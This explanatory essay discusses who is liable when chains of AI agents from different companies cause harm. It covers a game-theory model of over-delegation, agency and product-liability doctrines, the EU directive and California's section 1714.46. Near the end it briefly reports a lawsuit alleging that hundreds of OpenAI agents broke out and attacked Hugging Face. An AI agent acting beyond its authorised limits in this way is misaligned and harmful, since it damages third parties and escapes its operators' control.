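Liability rules may also affect how many handoffs there are. Hoshino's *The Price of Over-Delegation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, models this as a Stackelberg game. A regulator moves first by setting γ, the share of liability that developers bear, and the developers respond by deciding where to divide a sequence of tasks between agents. Each handoff loses context, adds auditing work and makes it less clear who is responsible, and some of this burden falls on other people.

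Under Hoshino's over-fragmentation theorem, developers who bear less than the full cost of their handoffs (γ below 1) will delegate more than is best for society. For example, suppose a first handoff saves the platform €10 per appeal, a second saves €6 and a third saves €3, while each causes an expected €5 of losses. A platform that bears the full €5 will make two handoffs. If it bears only half, each handoff costs it €2.50, so it will also make the third, which costs society €2 more than it saves.

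The game is an exact potential game, so when a developer changes its own choice, its gain or loss equals the change in a single function that is the same for every developer. This helps show that the developers' choices settle into an equilibrium. To prove that there is only one equilibrium, with a number of handoffs between the extremes, Hoshino treats that number as continuous, so a chain could have 2.4 handoffs. The proportion of welfare lost doesn't depend on the length of the workflow, the agents' productivity or the scale of the handoff costs.

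The best liability share may be below 1, because enforcement also costs money. The regulator should raise the share until the cost of enforcing a further increase equals the gain from it. At that point, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving the cost would cut the loss to about a quarter. Better logs could reduce the loss in this way if they made fault cheaper to prove.

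The theorem gives a reason to worry about liability caps. In the example with 300 letters, the platform bore 2% of the loss, yet it decides how many services its agent may call. However, the result depends on handoffs imposing costs on others. If sending the letter to a specialist translator made errors less likely, a rule that discouraged the handoff could leave appellants worse off. The model also has a single regulator that can choose the liability share, whereas several contracts and any applicable law determine the shares in the benefits chain.

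### Agents, contractors and component makers

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can bind the principal within the authority the principal has given. Under a related rule, respondeat superior, employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. But a business that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. If the consultancy owes the man a duty of care at all, it could argue that it chose the platform sensibly and that the translation company made the mistake.

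Non-delegable duties are an exception. A party with such a duty may hire someone else to do the work but remains responsible for the result. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could owe such a duty to a pupil injured in a swimming lesson run by an independent contractor. The man is in a somewhat similar position, since he depends on the agency and cannot choose who handles his appeal. But the pupil suffered a serious physical injury, and a court might well refuse to extend the duty to lost benefits.

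Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for describing the problems with AI agents, such as how much discretion to give them and how to ensure their loyalty. But the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work for systems that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. The risk of being fired by the consultancy may make a human translator more careful, but it won't have that effect on a translation agent, so the incentives have to apply to the company that runs the agent.

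Courts have so far been unsympathetic to companies that blame their AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice on fares and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI search summaries (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources.

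In *AI and Liability*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) welcome the Munich ruling and argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. By that reasoning, the consultancy could not excuse a faulty summary by pointing out that the agency had the original file. But Google and Air Canada presented the output to the public as their own, so these cases do not settle who pays when several companies' agents contribute to a mistake.

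Under the component parts doctrine in American product liability law, the maker of a sound part is generally not liable when someone else builds a defective product with it, unless the maker was substantially involved in integrating the part. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in June 2026, objects that the doctrine assumes someone chose the parts in advance. If an orchestrating agent finds the translation company during the task, a court has to decide whether the agent's developer assembled a product whose parts it never specified.

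Srinivasan raises similar objections to other doctrines. Respondeat superior requires a principal who authorised the agent's actions, but no human chose this combination of agents. The rules on joint wrongdoers could apply in theory, but the man can't prove which company contributed what without a record of each handoff.

These objections are strongest for agents that search for new services. If the platform's agent can call only two companies on a fixed list, a person at the platform did choose the parts. Even with an open search, someone chose to let the agent hire strangers, and a court could ask whether that choice was reasonable. The problem of proof is harder to answer because it remains even if everyone agrees on the doctrine.

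### The EU's product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. But it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally.

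The man's lost benefits are therefore not covered. Under the preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If ten months without money caused a medically recognised depression, he might be able to claim for that and for losses resulting from it, but not for the missing payments.

National negligence rules may still help him, though courts in many countries restrict claims for purely financial loss. The GDPR makes the consultancy fully liable to the agency for its sub-processors' data protection failures, but a bad translation doesn't necessarily count as one. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the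 European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

The directive would be far more useful to a patient. Suppose a hospital uses the same platform, the translation agent turns a dose of 5 mg into 50 mg, and a patient is injured. She could sue the platform company as the manufacturer. If the translation service counts as a defective component within the platform company's control, she could also sue the translation company. Each could be liable to her for the full amount, and neither could limit that liability by contract. A company that paid could seek a contribution from the other under national law. If the translation company was a small firm when it put its software on the market, the platform company may have waived that claim by contract.

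The directive concentrates liability to benefit the patient and lets the companies divide it afterwards. The translation company would also have a defence if the defect came from the product's design or the platform's instructions. If the orchestrating agent had asked for a "brief" translation and the translation left out a warning as a result, the company could try to use this defence.

The law also helps the patient prove her claim. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, which could include their logs. If a company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The companies can rebut these presumptions with evidence.

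Liability may also be hard to assign when agents choose their own suppliers. A manufacturer is liable for a component if it integrated the component or consented to someone else doing so. Under the preamble, merely making a connection technically possible does not count as consent. The platform could argue that it never agreed to a translation company that its agent found by itself. The patient could reply that the platform's own product made the connection. She could add that, under the preamble, manufacturers are liable for harm from products designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has yet had to decide.

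### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state enacted the section as AB 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

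If the man sued in California, the platform could not argue in its defence that its agent had acted on its own. But it could blame the translation company, which could blame the platform's instructions. Srinivasan complains that the law does not specify which of several companies loses this defence. The text seems to take it away from all of them. The gap is that it gives no rule for dividing the fault among them.

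The man would still need a reason to hold someone liable. Existing law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate basis if reasonable care cannot remove the risk from AI agents. If every company tested its agent properly and the dates still disappeared, the man might lose his case even though nobody could blame the AI.

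A current lawsuit may test how courts treat harm caused by AI agents. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI because 700 of its agents allegedly attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were OpenAI's own, so the case may not reveal much about chains of separate companies.

Srinivasan suggests three ways for legislators to fill the gap: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible. The presumption looks most promising for the benefits chain because the platform built and runs the orchestrating agent and could log every handoff. The man would have one company to sue. The platform could reduce its liability by showing that the translation company lost the dates, but would have to pay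 if it had kept no log. He would still need the platform to be solvent or insured, and the law to recognise lost benefits as a harm worth compensating.
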